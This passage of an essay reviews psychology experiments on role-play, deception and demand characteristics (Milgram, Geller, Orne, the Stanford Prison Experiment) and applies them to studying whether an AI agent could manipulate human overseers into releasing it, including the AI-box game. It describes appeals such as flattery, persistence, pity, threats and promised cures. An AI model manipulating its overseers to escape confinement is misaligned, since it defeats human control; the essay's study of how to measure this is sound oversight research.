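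Role-play can create other conditions easily. Movahedi noted that people can feel guilty, anxious, angry or disgusted just by imagining something. He concluded that researchers have to justify role-play, like deception, for each problem by showing that it produces the conditions the hypothesis names. They cannot defend a role-play on the grounds that the real experiment would be unethical or impossible. This is awkward for research on manipulative AI, where people often use acted or imagined cases because they cannot stage the real one.

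### How psychologists tested role-play

To settle the dispute, several researchers ran the same experiment twice, deceiving one group and asking the other to act. Geller reviews their results. In 1967 Martin Greenberg tried to reproduce Schachter's findings with students who sat at their desks and pretended to be about to take part in an experiment with electric shocks. Telling them to expect a more frightening experiment did not have the intended effect. The predicted pattern appeared only when Greenberg regrouped the students by how anxious they said they had actually been. In 1970 Willis and Willis found that actors, like deceived participants, conformed more to people who seemed good at the task, but did not show a subtler effect that depended on how the experimenter had presented the task. In 1974 David Holmes and David Bennett found that actors could report as much anxiety as deceived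 participants, but did not have the same physical responses.

These results fit Freedman's suspicion well. Anyone could guess that people defer to experts, so actors could reproduce that effect by doing what they expected to do. They would be less likely to guess the subtle effect, and they could not fake a physiological response. But in a further conformity study in 1972, Wahl found that actors did respond to the way the task was presented, as deceived participants had, so they may have been able to reproduce more than the obvious effects. That same year Arthur Miller reviewed the early studies and judged the prospects for role-play as an alternative to deception "very poor". He also warned that identical results need not have identical causes, so even a perfect match would not have shown that the method was sound.

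Results depended heavily on how much the experimenter told the actors. In some studies they were "prebriefed" and knew every trick in advance, while in others they were "forewarned" and knew only that there might be some deception. Bassett and colleagues report that forewarned actors had matched deceived participants in every test they knew of, but prebriefed actors had matched them only sometimes. This is weaker evidence for role-play than it seems, because a forewarned participant who doesn't know which part is false can still be fooled by it, so a researcher who relies on forewarning has not really given up deception.

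Greenwood (1983), in *Role-playing as an experimental strategy in social psychology*, defended active role-play and complained that most of these tests had been unfair to it. He thought the effects social psychologists study arise from relations between people, which laboratory experiments easily disturb, and that active role-play might avoid this problem. He agreed that whether it does so is an empirical question. But most of the role-playing groups had lacked realism and involvement, as Greenberg's students surely did. Researchers had also judged role-play by whether it agreed with deceptive experiments, whose own validity was in doubt. If deceived participants were suspicious, or were trying to be good subjects, a role-play that gave a different result might have been more accurate.

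His first complaint is well supported, since a student pretending at a desk is closer to imagining than to acting. The second is right in principle, but it makes role-play harder to test, because researchers can no longer use deception as the standard and need another. Greenwood proposed judging both methods by their experimental realism. If that only means involvement, it is open to Movahedi's objection that people can be deeply involved in a situation that lacks the condition being studied. Behaviour outside the laboratory would be a better standard when researchers can observe it.

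### What deception costs

Greenwood's doubts about deception depend partly on whether it still works on people who expect it. Hertwig and Ortmann searched the literature up to June 2006 and found 14 conformity studies that compared participants who said afterwards that they had suspected a trick with participants who had not. In ten of them, the suspicious participants conformed less, and the effect was medium to large where it could be calculated. The other four showed no significant difference.

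Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference. Independent-minded people may be both more suspicious and less inclined to conform, and someone who resisted the group might later explain this to herself by saying she had seen through the set-up. Experiments in which the researcher plants the suspicion avoid both problems. Hertwig and Ortmann found eight such experiments, with mixed results. A vague warning that psychologists sometimes deceive people usually changed little, while a specific tip-off about the study's purpose usually changed behaviour on at least some measures.

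If suspicious people resist manipulation as they resist group pressure, an experiment that deceives participants about an AI system will make overseers look harder to manipulate than they are. The error could also go the other way. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a dispute over the "weapons effect", the claim that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. Page and Scheidt reproduced the effect in only one of three experiments, and there only among people who had been in a deception experiment within the previous month. Other researchers said such failures occurred because participants were not naive, but both sides agreed that experience of deception could change the results.

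People can also suspect that a real event is staged. During a mock-jury study in the 1980s, one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five said they had wondered whether it was staged, and two looked for hidden observers even as they helped. The only person who helped the juror promptly had never taken a psychology course. A company that tests its staff with fake dangerous requests from an AI agent might teach them to pay attention, but it might also teach them that a strange request is probably a test.

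Experimental economists concluded that the risks were too great and in effect banned deception. They regard participants' trust as a shared resource that one researcher can use up for everyone else. Psychologists have kept the method and limited the damage, in part by recruiting new students each year. Kimmel calls deception a last resort, but his own surveys found active deception in up to 40% of the studies in leading social psychology journals.

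Role-play raises its own ethical problems when it works well. V. Lee Hamilton, whom Geller quotes, warned in 1974 that as the distance between a person and a role shrinks, the anxiety and fear become real. A role-play as convincing as real manipulation might leave participants feeling manipulated, even though they had agreed to take part.

### A gatekeeper who knows there is no AI

Freedman's first argument counts more against Yudkowsky's opponents than against his game. Someone who says that no AI could ever talk him into releasing it is predicting his own behaviour in a situation he has only imagined. This is non-active role-play, which both camps agreed was a poor guide. The gatekeeper in the game does more than predict, because someone spends two hours trying to change his mind. But Freedman's second argument still applies. Nobody has a theory of when people who release the AI in the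 game would also do so at work, and there is no record of real confinements for comparison.

Mixon's theory helps less than it first seems to. A real guard and a gatekeeper in the game both know the rule that the AI must be kept in. We want to find out whether they will follow it under pressure, and on Mixon's own account this looks more like performance than knowledge of the rules. We would expect belief to affect performance, because the guard thinks that people may die if she gives in, while the gatekeeper knows that he will lose ten dollars.

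The gatekeeper may also be following a different rule, as Movahedi warned. Someone who has agreed to play a game may feel obliged to engage with the other player's story, reward a clever move or bring the scene to a satisfying end, while a real guard has no such obligations. Yudkowsky's rules reduce this problem by letting the gatekeeper be as stubborn as he likes, but he may still want a good game.

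Cooper's point about catching people off guard suggests an error in the other direction. The gatekeeper knows that the other player will try to manipulate him and may lie, and he knows when the attempt will begin. An employee who approves an AI agent's requests all day may have no idea that one of them is an attempt at manipulation. A gatekeeper who gives in despite the warning is better evidence of human weakness than one who had no warning. So the gatekeeper's preparation may make release less likely in the game than in real life, while knowing that nothing terrible will follow may make it more likely. We don't know which effect is larger, and it probably varies from player to player.

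Whether acting can replace belief depends largely on how the AI player wins. If he makes the gatekeeper feel rude for ignoring someone who has been typing for two hours, the guilt is real. Fatigue, curiosity and flattery also work on the gatekeeper directly. But if the AI player promises a cure for cancer, no cure exists, so to accept the offer the gatekeeper has to act as though he wanted the cure and feared the AI as much as he would if both were real. His decision to release the AI is then mostly evidence of how he thinks such a bargain should go. Pity for the imprisoned AI falls somewhere in between, since people do feel real pity for fictional characters. Because players keep their conversations secret, outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of appeal succeeded.

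In 2002 researchers could not easily have compared this game with a deceptive version, because few people would have believed they were talking to a persuasive AI. They would believe it now. A researcher could tell half of the participants, chosen at random, that a laboratory will really give an AI system access to the internet if they approve it, and ask the other half to act as if this were true. Both groups would talk to the same system. If the participants who were acting released it far more often, that would suggest that people release the AI in the game in large part because their decision has no consequences. If the two groups released it equally often, Miller's warning about identical results would still apply, and the researcher would have to read the conversations to see whether the same appeals had worked on both. The researcher would also need to ask the deceived participants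 whether they had believed the story.

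## What happened when obedience experiments were acted out

Researchers have compared people who acted out Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with people who believed it was real. In the early 1960s Milgram, a psychologist, tested whether ordinary people would give a stranger severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Other people have predicted the outcome from a description, and others have acted the experiment out knowing that the shocks were fake. The experiment is a fair model of one part of overseeing an AI, since someone keeps pressing a person to do what he has good reason to refuse. But the pressure came from a scientist giving orders, and an AI agent asking for approval would usually have no such authority.

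### The experiment people believed in

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man drew lots with a supposed second volunteer, an accountant Milgram had trained for the part. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role. He watched the experimenter strap the accountant, now the "learner", into a chair in the next room, and he received a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

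The teacher then sat at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and moved up one switch for every wrong answer. The learner felt no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". He stopped the session only if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

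Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) pressed the last switch. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and groaned, and one had such a violent fit of nervous laughter that Milgram halted the session.

The 65% figure comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. He ran 23, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts. The rate was 1 in 40 when the teachers chose the shock level themselves and 37 in 40 when somebody else pressed the switches. The overall average tells us little about people in general because it depends on which versions Milgram happened to run. The differences between versions are more informative, and Haslam and colleagues found eight features that predicted how many people obeyed, including how far away the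 experimenter was, how close the learner was, and whether other teachers rebelled.

### What people predicted

Milgram gave 14 Yale psychology students a detailed description of the experiment and asked them how 100 Americans would behave in it. The students estimated that between zero and three would reach 450 volts, with an average estimate of 1.2. Psychiatrists underestimated obedience even more. In a version where the learner also screamed, 62.5% of participants went to the end, which Haslam and colleagues say was about 500 times the psychiatrists' estimate.

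Milgram thought the students might have underestimated how many people would obey because they were far removed from the situation and a description could not convey it fully. But observers who knew all the details and watched sessions through a one-way mirror also underestimated the number.

Mixon thought the descriptions were at fault. He read people part of an account of the experiment and asked them to describe the rest. Geller reports that Mixon obtained predicted obedience rates from zero to 90% by changing what the account included. This shows that a prediction can be right if the description contains the right cues. But a researcher needs to know which description matches the real situation, and Mixon could check his only because Milgram had already run the experiment.

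People sometimes predict other people's behavior more accurately than their own. In *Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior*, Sakai (2012) showed Japanese students a video of a line-judging experiment, filmed from the seat of a participant who hears five people give wrong answers before his turn. Sakai told 96 of the students how the experiment worked. Half wrote down what a typical student at their university would answer and gave the wrong answer 38.2% of the time, the same rate as the deceived participants in the original experiment. The other half answered as if they were taking part themselves and were wrong 12.7% of the time.

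Sakai concluded that predicting a typical person works better than role-play. However, his role-players wrote their answers privately in front of a screen and never had to contradict anybody aloud, so they were closer to imagining the situation than to acting it out. The students who made predictions also got the average right but underestimated how much people differ (the standard deviation was 2.79 errors for the predictions, against 4.15 for the deceived participants). And Milgram's students had also been predicting other people, but their average was too low by a factor of more than fifty.

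### Acting with a paper shock generator

In 1972 Mixon published a version of Milgram's experiment that participants acted out. They knew that there would be no shocks but acted as if there were. Mixon used a paper diagram of the shock machine and read both the experimenter's and the learner's lines himself. In the version closest to Milgram's, six of the ten men went to the last switch. So did all ten women in a group with a female experimenter, but only four of ten graduate students who already knew Milgram's work. Some participants trembled, gasped or laughed nervously.

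Six of Mixon's ten actors went to the end, which is close to Milgram's 65%, but ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. If the true rate among actors were 65%, exactly six of ten would go to the end about 24% of the time. If the true rate were only 40%, the same result would still occur about 11% of the time. Mixon's result is therefore only about twice as probable at Milgram's rate as at the much lower one.

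Geller, who later ran a larger acted version, doubted that anybody could respond to Mixon's paper machine and read-out screams as if they were real. He suspected that the design had helped people predict what would happen more than it had helped them act it out.

O'Leary, Willis and Tomich ran an acted version of Milgram's experiment in 1970. They told students that the "victim" received no shocks, and 70% of the students continued to the end of the shock scale. They then asked how painful the last few shocks had been. Students who answered in role gave almost the same ratings as Milgram's participants, but their ratings fell to nearly zero when they stepped out of the role. The students also showed less nervousness than Milgram's participants, and some showed none. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett found a similar gap between what actors reported and how their bodies responded. People can evidently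 give the right answer on a questionnaire without being in the state it is meant to measure.

### Involved and detached actors

Geller's dissertation is the most careful of these studies. Milgram supervised it and lent him the original equipment. Geller recruited 91 men in New York who did not know about Milgram's experiment. So that the men would believe the shocks were fake, a "project director" who took no part in the acting told them so. Each man then acted out one of three versions. In the standard one, the learner had a history of heart trouble and screamed. In another, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. In the third, the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted.

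Geller expected the results to depend on how involved each man became, so two judges rated the men's seriousness, gestures and voices from videotapes. He then compared the most involved third of the men in each version with the least involved third. The table shows how many men went to 450 volts. The involvement groups are smaller because some recordings failed.

| Version | Deceived participants | All actors | Most involved actors | Least involved actors |
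|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 (65%) | 16 of 31 (52%) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Learner may leave when he wants | 16 of 40 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Geller found no statistically significant difference in obedience between actors and deceived participants in any of the three versions, but this does not show that the two groups behave alike. In the standard version, the data are compatible with a true obedience rate among actors anywhere from about 36 percentage points below the deceived participants' rate to about 10 points above it.

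The actors responded less to changes in the situation than the deceived participants did. When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell by about 42 points among the deceived participants but by only 18 among the actors, a drop small enough to be due to chance. When the learner reserved the right to leave, obedience fell from 65% to 40% among Milgram's deceived participants and by less than two points among the actors. Geller counted this second result as a success for role-play because he regarded Milgram's drop as statistically insignificant. But on an ordinary test, chance would produce a drop that large only a few times in a hundred, so the actors may have missed a real effect.

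Involvement seems to explain part of this. Across the three versions, 19 of the 29 least involved men went to the end, compared with 11 of the 29 most involved. Geller argues that detached actors never forgot that nobody was being hurt, so they had no reason to refuse. One of them smiled and told the screaming learner to shut up. Among the least involved men who obeyed, 12 of 19 later said that they would not have acted at all the same way if they had thought the shocks were real. Their answers fit Geller's explanation, though they are also predictions, and probably flattering ones.

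The judges' ratings could be partly circular, because a man who argues his way out of the experiment looks more involved than one who quietly presses switches. Geller therefore looked at ratings of the first three minutes, before the judges could know who would refuse. The men who later defied the experimenter already scored higher on average, so circularity is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the men's own ratings of their involvement did not distinguish those who obeyed from those who refused.

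During the session, 8 of the 30 men acting in the standard version thought the shocks were real or were unsure, despite what they had been told. Afterwards, six men across the three versions were still not certain that the shocks had been fake, and the judges had rated five of them as highly involved. So the most involved actors may resemble deceived participants partly because a few of them half believed in the shocks. The sessions were also hard on the men. One cried afterwards, and Geller decided never to put participants under such stress again.

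### Why equal percentages can have different causes

Suppose 100 people believe the shocks are real, another 100 know they are fake and act as if they were real, and 65 in each group press the last switch. The believers may obey because they cannot bring themselves to defy the experimenter to his face, while the actors may obey because pressing a switch is harmless and easier than arguing. The experimenter's leaving the room would remove much of the believers' reason to obey but none of the actors'. A researcher who tested both groups only with the experimenter present would wrongly conclude that acting had reproduced obedience.

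This is why Geller ran three versions. If actors and believers respond in the same way to several changes, they are more likely to be responding for the same reasons. Obedience rates among his most involved actors roughly followed the pattern among Milgram's participants (50%, 22% and 40%, against 65%, 23% and 40%), while rates among the least involved changed less. He called the agreement remarkable, but one more obedient man among the nine who took orders by telephone would have raised 22% to 33%. Geller calculated that with groups this small, a difference between two rates had to exceed 45 percentage points to be statistically significant.

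The causes are disputed even for the deceptive experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated a version of it but stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. Jarrett reports in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (2011) that 70% were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's study. Of Milgram's participants who passed that point, 79% continued to 450 volts. If the same proportion of Burger's had done so, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts, but this is an extrapolation.

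Burger's team also found that the experimenter's replies worked less well the more they sounded like orders. Everyone who heard "You have no other choice, you must go on" refused. The researchers took this as a sign that the experiment may not be about obedience to orders. But the experimenter used that reply only on people who had already resisted three times, so only the most reluctant participants heard it. To find out whether orders backfire, researchers would have to assign the replies at random.

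### Did Milgram's participants believe in the shocks?

If many of Milgram's participants saw through the deception, his experiment was partly a role-play too, and the similarity between his results and those of acted versions would prove less. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, participants believed the shocks were real. Asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been, on a scale from 1 to 14, they gave an average of 13.42. That rating is less persuasive because O'Leary's students gave almost the same ratings while knowing there had been no shocks.

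In 1968 Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that participants could see through Milgram's set-up, because an experimenter who stays calm while a man screams next door is probably not letting him come to harm. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter on the dispute over Milgram's work, gives Milgram's reply. He said that only a minority of participants had expressed serious doubts in a follow-up questionnaire, and that some of those might have found it easier to think they had known all along than to admit what they had been willing to do. He added that the experimenter's power over people came from their trust in him.

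That last point combines two different beliefs. A participant might trust the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but would do no lasting damage, or he might think there were no shocks. He has agreed to hurt somebody only in the first case. Mixon's later acted experiments suggest that beliefs about safety strongly affect obedience. According to *The Obedience Experiments*, far fewer people obeyed when he weakened the hints that the learner would be unharmed, and more obeyed when he gave them reason to think the learner was safe. Mixon thought Milgram's participants might also have continued because they assumed nothing terrible could happen in a laboratory. Mixon's participants were acting, though, so his results suggest this explanation but are not direct evidence for it.

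More direct evidence lay unpublished in Milgram's archive for decades. His assistant Taketo Murata had compared participants who said they fully believed the learner was in pain with those who had some doubt. Gina Perry and colleagues published a reanalysis in 2020. In 18 of the 23 versions, the full believers stopped at a lower average voltage than the doubters. A split this lopsided would be rare if belief made no difference, which suggests that doubt about the shocks raised the experiment's famous obedience rates.

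It doesn't prove this, because the participants reported their beliefs after they had obeyed or refused. Milgram's point about defensiveness applies here, since a man who had gone to 450 volts had more reason to say he never believed the shocks were real. Both explanations could be true. Either way, belief varied among the people Milgram deceived, as it did among Geller's actors, so the two groups are less distinct than the words "deceived" and "acted" suggest.

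### Other tasks, and a victim made of pixels

Comparisons in other tasks show that how closely actors match deceived participants depends on the task and on how the researcher sets up the acting. In Willis and Willis's 1970 conformity study, the actors all knew exactly what was false, and they did not show its subtler effect. In the same year, Horowitz and Rothschild compared fully informed actors like these with forewarned actors, who had been told only that there would be some deception. Geller reports that only the forewarned actors behaved like deceived participants. The gatekeeper in the AI-box game is fully informed, because he knows that there is no AI.

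The Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers ran a larger set of comparisons in the 1980s and 1990s, using a task closer to office work. An experimenter told participants to make discouraging remarks to a job applicant during a test, until the applicant failed it and lost the job. In the two basic versions, 83% and 91% of the deceived participants made all the remarks. *The Obedience Experiments* reports that the acted versions came closer to these results when participants took a more active role, playing the part rather than responding to a description. This is some of the best support for Mixon's distinction between acting and imagining.

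Two of their other results bear on people who supervise AI systems. Telling participants beforehand what the experiment would involve did not reduce obedience, so a warning may not protect an overseer much. Obedience did fall when participants were told they were legally responsible for their actions. That effect would be hard to reproduce in an acted study, because people who are only playing a part face no real legal risk.

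In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues ran the experiment in virtual reality. The learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three could see and hear her, while the other 11 communicated with her only by text. Those who saw and heard her tended to speak, act and show physical signs of stress as if the situation were real. So people can be upset by a victim they know is not real, which helps to explain why Mixon's participants trembled.

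The AI-box game uses only text, so the contrast between seeing and reading matters there. A gatekeeper who reads that the AI is suffering may feel less than he would if he heard a voice. The virtual learner's distress gave people a reason to stop, but a confined AI's distress would give the gatekeeper a reason to let it out, so text may make him less likely to do so.

### Which way acting pushes the result

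Knowing that a situation is unreal can remove a person's reasons to resist or to give in. In Milgram's experiment, the main reason to refuse was the learner's pain. Geller's detached actors knew the learner felt none, so they tended to obey. In a conformity experiment, the pretence removes a reason to give in. Sakai's role-players knew the others were lying and conformed a third as often as deceived participants did.

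An acted study of an AI agent asking its overseer for approval could find too many approvals or too few, depending on how the agent manipulates her. If the agent wears her down with flattery or persistence, the pretence removes the danger that should make her refuse, and the study will probably find too many. If the agent uses a threat or a promise, that is also only pretend, and the study could find too few. Researchers have to consider each kind of manipulation separately before they can say whether an acted result is likely to be too high or too low.

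Evidence that some people will do something has to come from people who had a real reason to refuse. Acted obedience alone could not have established that ordinary people will go to 450 volts when they think they are hurting someone, because an actor can press every switch without thinking anyone is being hurt. It took a deceptive experiment to show that, and Perry's reanalysis does not overturn the finding, because some participants who fully believed they were hurting someone also went to the end. A release in the AI-box game has the same weakness as an actor's obedience, because the pretence makes it easier to let the AI out.

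For claims about rates, the obedience studies are more encouraging than Freedman would have expected. The acted versions closest to Milgram's experiment gave rates between 52% and 70%, while informed people working from a description had predicted about 1%. A researcher with only an acted version would have estimated the rate much better than Milgram's students did. But as Freedman argued, only the deceptive experiment could show that the estimate was good. The researcher could not have assumed it was, because acted and deceptive results matched poorly in some conformity studies.

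Acted experiments can also understate the difference between two conditions. When the experimenter left the room, obedience among Geller's actors changed in the same direction as among the deceived participants, but by less than half as much, and the actors who stayed detached obeyed fairly often in every version. A company might use an acted experiment to test whether a second approver makes its staff more likely to refuse a dangerous request. If half the participants approve everything because they know nothing is at stake, the safeguard can change only the other half's decisions, and the company may abandon a measure that would have worked.

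## When participants do what they think is expected

Participants in an experiment usually wonder what it is for, and their conclusion can change how they behave, whether the researcher has deceived them or asked them to play a role.

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) gave the name "demand characteristics" to all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to participants. They include campus rumours, the wording of the advertisement, and what the experimenter says and hints. The procedure itself can be a cue. If students take the same test twice with a treatment in between, they will realise that the researcher expects their scores to change.

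### How far people will go for an experimenter

Orne, who studied hypnosis, wanted a task so tedious that people would soon refuse to continue unless they were hypnotised. His team gave each participant a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, said "Continue to work; I will return eventually", and left. Five and a half hours later, the participant was still working, and the experimenter gave up.

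The team then made the task pointless as well as long. After finishing each sheet, participants had to tear it into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still kept going for several hours, and said afterwards that they thought it was an endurance test or something similar. Orne called this work highly informal, and each group had three or four people, so it illustrates how compliant participants can be but doesn't measure how common such compliance is.

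Orne thought that participants comply because they value science and want the study to succeed. Many ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. If such participants work out the hypothesis, they may help to confirm it, often without realising. But Orne also noticed that when the purpose is too obvious, people tend to respond in the opposite direction because they worry about giving a dishonest result. He suspected that cues have the most influence when they convey the study's purpose without making it obvious.

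### Asking people who do not take part

Orne proposed checking for this problem by questioning people from the same population as the participants. The researcher shows them the materials and explains exactly what they would have to do, without having them take part. They then say what they think the study is meant to prove and how they would have responded. If their answers match what the participants did, the cues alone could have produced the result.

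Orne described the technique as an approximation, not a proof. Outsiders might predict a result correctly just because they know how people behave. Most of us could predict that people will jump at a sudden loud bang, but they don't jump to please the experimenter. A wrong prediction is easier to interpret. Milgram's students expected about 1% of people to go to 450 volts, so a wish to produce the obvious result is a poor explanation for the 65% who did.

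A researcher can get stronger evidence by changing the cues and keeping everything else the same. Orne and Karl Scheibe did this with sensory deprivation, in which people report strange experiences after hours with little to see or hear. Their participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, ice water and a sandwich, so they were deprived of very little. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button". The experimenters gave a control group of ten no button and told them they were only controls. The first group did worse, as predicted, on 13 of the 14 measures the researchers could quantify. Only six of the differences were significant even at the lenient 10% level, but a combined test gave a probability of 0.001. Some effects that researchers had attributed to deprivation may therefore have come from the forms and the button.

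### The Stanford Prison Experiment

The best-known dispute about demand characteristics concerns a role-play. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in the basement of Stanford University's psychology building. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether prisons are brutal because of the people in them or because of the situation. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that they advertised for men to join a study of "prison life" at $15 a day. From 75 applicants they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners. Eleven guards and ten prisoners provided the data.

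Zimbardo acted as the prison's superintendent and an undergraduate assistant as its warden. The day before the prisoners arrived, they held an orientation meeting for the guards. According to the published account, they asked the guards to maintain "the reasonable degree of order" that the prison needed, forbade physical violence and deliberately said little else about how to behave. The guards generally believed that the study was about the prisoners.

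Local police arrested the prisoners at home without warning. In the basement, the prisoners had to strip and then wear numbered smocks and an ankle chain, while the guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried batons. Within two days the prisoners rebelled, and the guards put the rebellion down with fire extinguishers. The guards then became harsher, stretching the roll-calls from ten minutes to several hours and locking prisoners in an unlit closet. Five prisoners had to leave early, four because of crying, rage or acute anxiety and one because of a rash that the researchers considered psychosomatic. The researchers had planned to continue for two weeks, but these reactions disturbed them so much that they stopped after six days.

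Haney and colleagues concluded that the situation had made normal young men cruel. Random assignment supports part of this, since the men who became guards should not have differed systematically from those who became prisoners. The researchers also thought they had gone further than Milgram, because no experimenter stood over the guards giving orders. They wrote that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power of the role. But the guards did not all behave alike. The researchers judged that at least a third became far more aggressive than they would have expected in a simulation, while others were tough but fair and a few hardly used their power.

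Recruitment may also have contributed. *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007) describes a test in which researchers placed nearly the same advertisement with and without the words "of prison life". The men who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, among other traits. Recruitment could not explain why guards and prisoners behaved differently, but it might explain why things got so bad. But the Stanford researchers had screened their applicants, and the men they chose scored within the normal range on personality tests.

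Haney and colleagues accepted that demand characteristics had some influence. As evidence that the men had gone beyond acting, they cited how the men behaved when they thought nobody was watching. In the cells, 90% of prisoners' conversations were about prison matters such as food and harassment. Guards often treated prisoners worse on the way to the toilet, out of range of the recording equipment. One guard conspired to keep a prisoner in the closet all night and tried to hide it from the experimenters, who he thought were too soft.

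The cell conversations are weak evidence. The prisoners really were locked in a basement with bad food and hostile guards, so anyone in their place might have talked about it. The harassment near the toilet is better evidence, but a guard who believed his job was to create a realistic prison for a study of prisoners had a reason to harass them off camera too. The hardest behavior to explain as an attempt to please the experimenters is that of the guard who hid his actions from them. But a single incident is weak evidence about the guards as a group.

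### What outsiders predicted

In 1975, Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi ran a check similar to Orne's. They gave 185 college students in the Boston area a questionnaire that described the procedure and asked what the researchers expected to find and how the participants would behave. Of the students who did not already know the study, about four in five worked out the hypothesis, and about 90% predicted that the guards would be hostile and oppressive. Predictions about the prisoners split almost evenly among rebellion, passivity and a mixture of the two. Banuazizi and Movahedi concluded that the guards, and to a lesser extent the prisoners, had acted out stereotypes they already held.

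Fewer of the students (47%) predicted that they themselves would behave aggressively as guards. Sakai later found a similar gap between what students expected of a typical person and of themselves. In the Stanford case, though, the lower figure may be closer to the truth, because so many of the guards were not especially cruel. If all 11 had simply acted out the stereotype, their behaviour should have varied less.

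Three replies appeared in the same journal later that year. In one, a Stanford psychologist who had not been directly involved in the study pointed out that the prisoners could not have been following a shared stereotype if outsiders did not agree on how prisoners would behave. The prisoners had also rebelled first and become passive only after the guards crushed the rebellion, which looks more like reacting to events than performing a role. He added that a person can fake distress but not a rash, and that the researchers would never have run the study if they had expected breakdowns.

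Banuazizi and Movahedi agreed that role-playing did not adequately explain the prisoners' behaviour, and said that they had played it down for that reason. They had assumed that prisoners knew they could leave whenever they wanted. If nobody had made this clear, they suggested, the prisoners might have been frustrated because they were really confined, not only acting. Evidence for this emerged decades later. The Psychologist's *Time to change the story* reports that Zimbardo told the prisoners they could not leave, and that this disturbed them.

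The argument about the guards was harder to settle. Two of the replies asked how acting out a stereotype differs from what real guards do. A new guard in a real prison may have had little training and know only what he has seen in films, so his behaviour may also begin as an imitation. If people bring the same expectations to a role-play as to a real prison, the role-play has reproduced part of that prison. The other reply argued that people fully involved in a role-play can discover things none of them expected, because each has to respond to the others.

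Banuazizi and Movahedi answered that two people can behave the same way for different reasons. Real guards work within informal arrangements that take years to develop, including rewards, alliances and ways of keeping order, and the basement had none of these. They also noticed that the defenders had changed the theory. The experiment was supposed to show that the cause of the guards' cruelty lay in the prison, but if real guards are cruel because of the ideas they bring to work, the cause lies partly in the guards.

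The students who answered their questionnaire may have predicted hostile guards because the procedure made the researchers' wishes plain, or because they correctly understood what power does to people. The answers fit both explanations. To tell them apart, somebody needed to know what the researchers had said to the guards.

### What the guards had been told

In a film of the Stanford prison experiment released in 1992, Zimbardo tells the guards at their orientation that they can create boredom and "a sense of fear to some degree" in the prisoners, and that "we" will take away their individuality. Psychologists have since tested the effect of this orientation by randomly giving people either the Stanford expectations or a plain description of the study, then asking them to imagine being guards. Those given the Stanford expectations thought the investigator expected more hostility, and they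 expected more of it from other guards and from themselves. Although they only imagined the situation, this is good evidence that the orientation conveyed an expectation of hostility.

Much more evidence became available when Stanford put Zimbardo's archive online. Thibault Le Texier published what he found there in a book in 2018 and an article in 2019. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel summarise his evidence in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* and add their own analysis of a recording. After Zimbardo's briefing, the warden spent another five or six hours with the guards. He told them to give orders, not requests, and warned that if they did nothing, "we're just playing a game". According to the official account, the guards helped write the prison's 17 rules, but 11 were copied from the warden's earlier mock prison and most of the other six were adapted from its rules.

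The instructions continued once the prisoners had arrived. One guard wrote that the warden or Zimbardo had told him to take a hard attitude on Wednesday after being lenient on Tuesday. Another wrote to Zimbardo after the study that the warden had given the guards "very good sado-creative ideas", such as blowing whistles outside the cells at night. A third said he thought the experiment was important and that being "guard-like" was part of finding out how people react to oppression. He almost perfectly fits Orne's description of a participant who wants the study to succeed.

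In the recording, the warden meets with a guard who had been holding back. He told the guard that every guard had to be "what we call a tough Guard" and that the experiment would fall apart if the guards did. He used "we", "our" or "us" 57 times, about once every 30 words. Haslam and colleagues interpret this as leadership. They argue that people seldom become cruel just because they are given a role, and more often do so when a leader persuades them that they belong to the same group, that the group has a worthy cause, and that the cause requires harshness.

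The meeting clearly shows what the warden wanted, but not that his methods worked, because the guard kept resisting. Recordings also cover less than a tenth of the study, and the guards made several of their remarks afterwards, when they had reason to shift the blame. Haslam and colleagues answer the concern about blame by citing a guard who dropped out because the orientation led him to expect too much harassment, and who had done nothing he needed to excuse.

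In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* (2018), Zimbardo denied that his critics had any substantial evidence against the experiment's main conclusion, which he took to be that situations and systems can strongly influence how people behave. In *Statement by Craig Haney* (2018), Haney complained of inaccuracies and personal attacks. By August the two sides had agreed on a joint statement calling for open and respectful debate, published in The Psychologist as *Debate about ideas, not about personalities* (2018).

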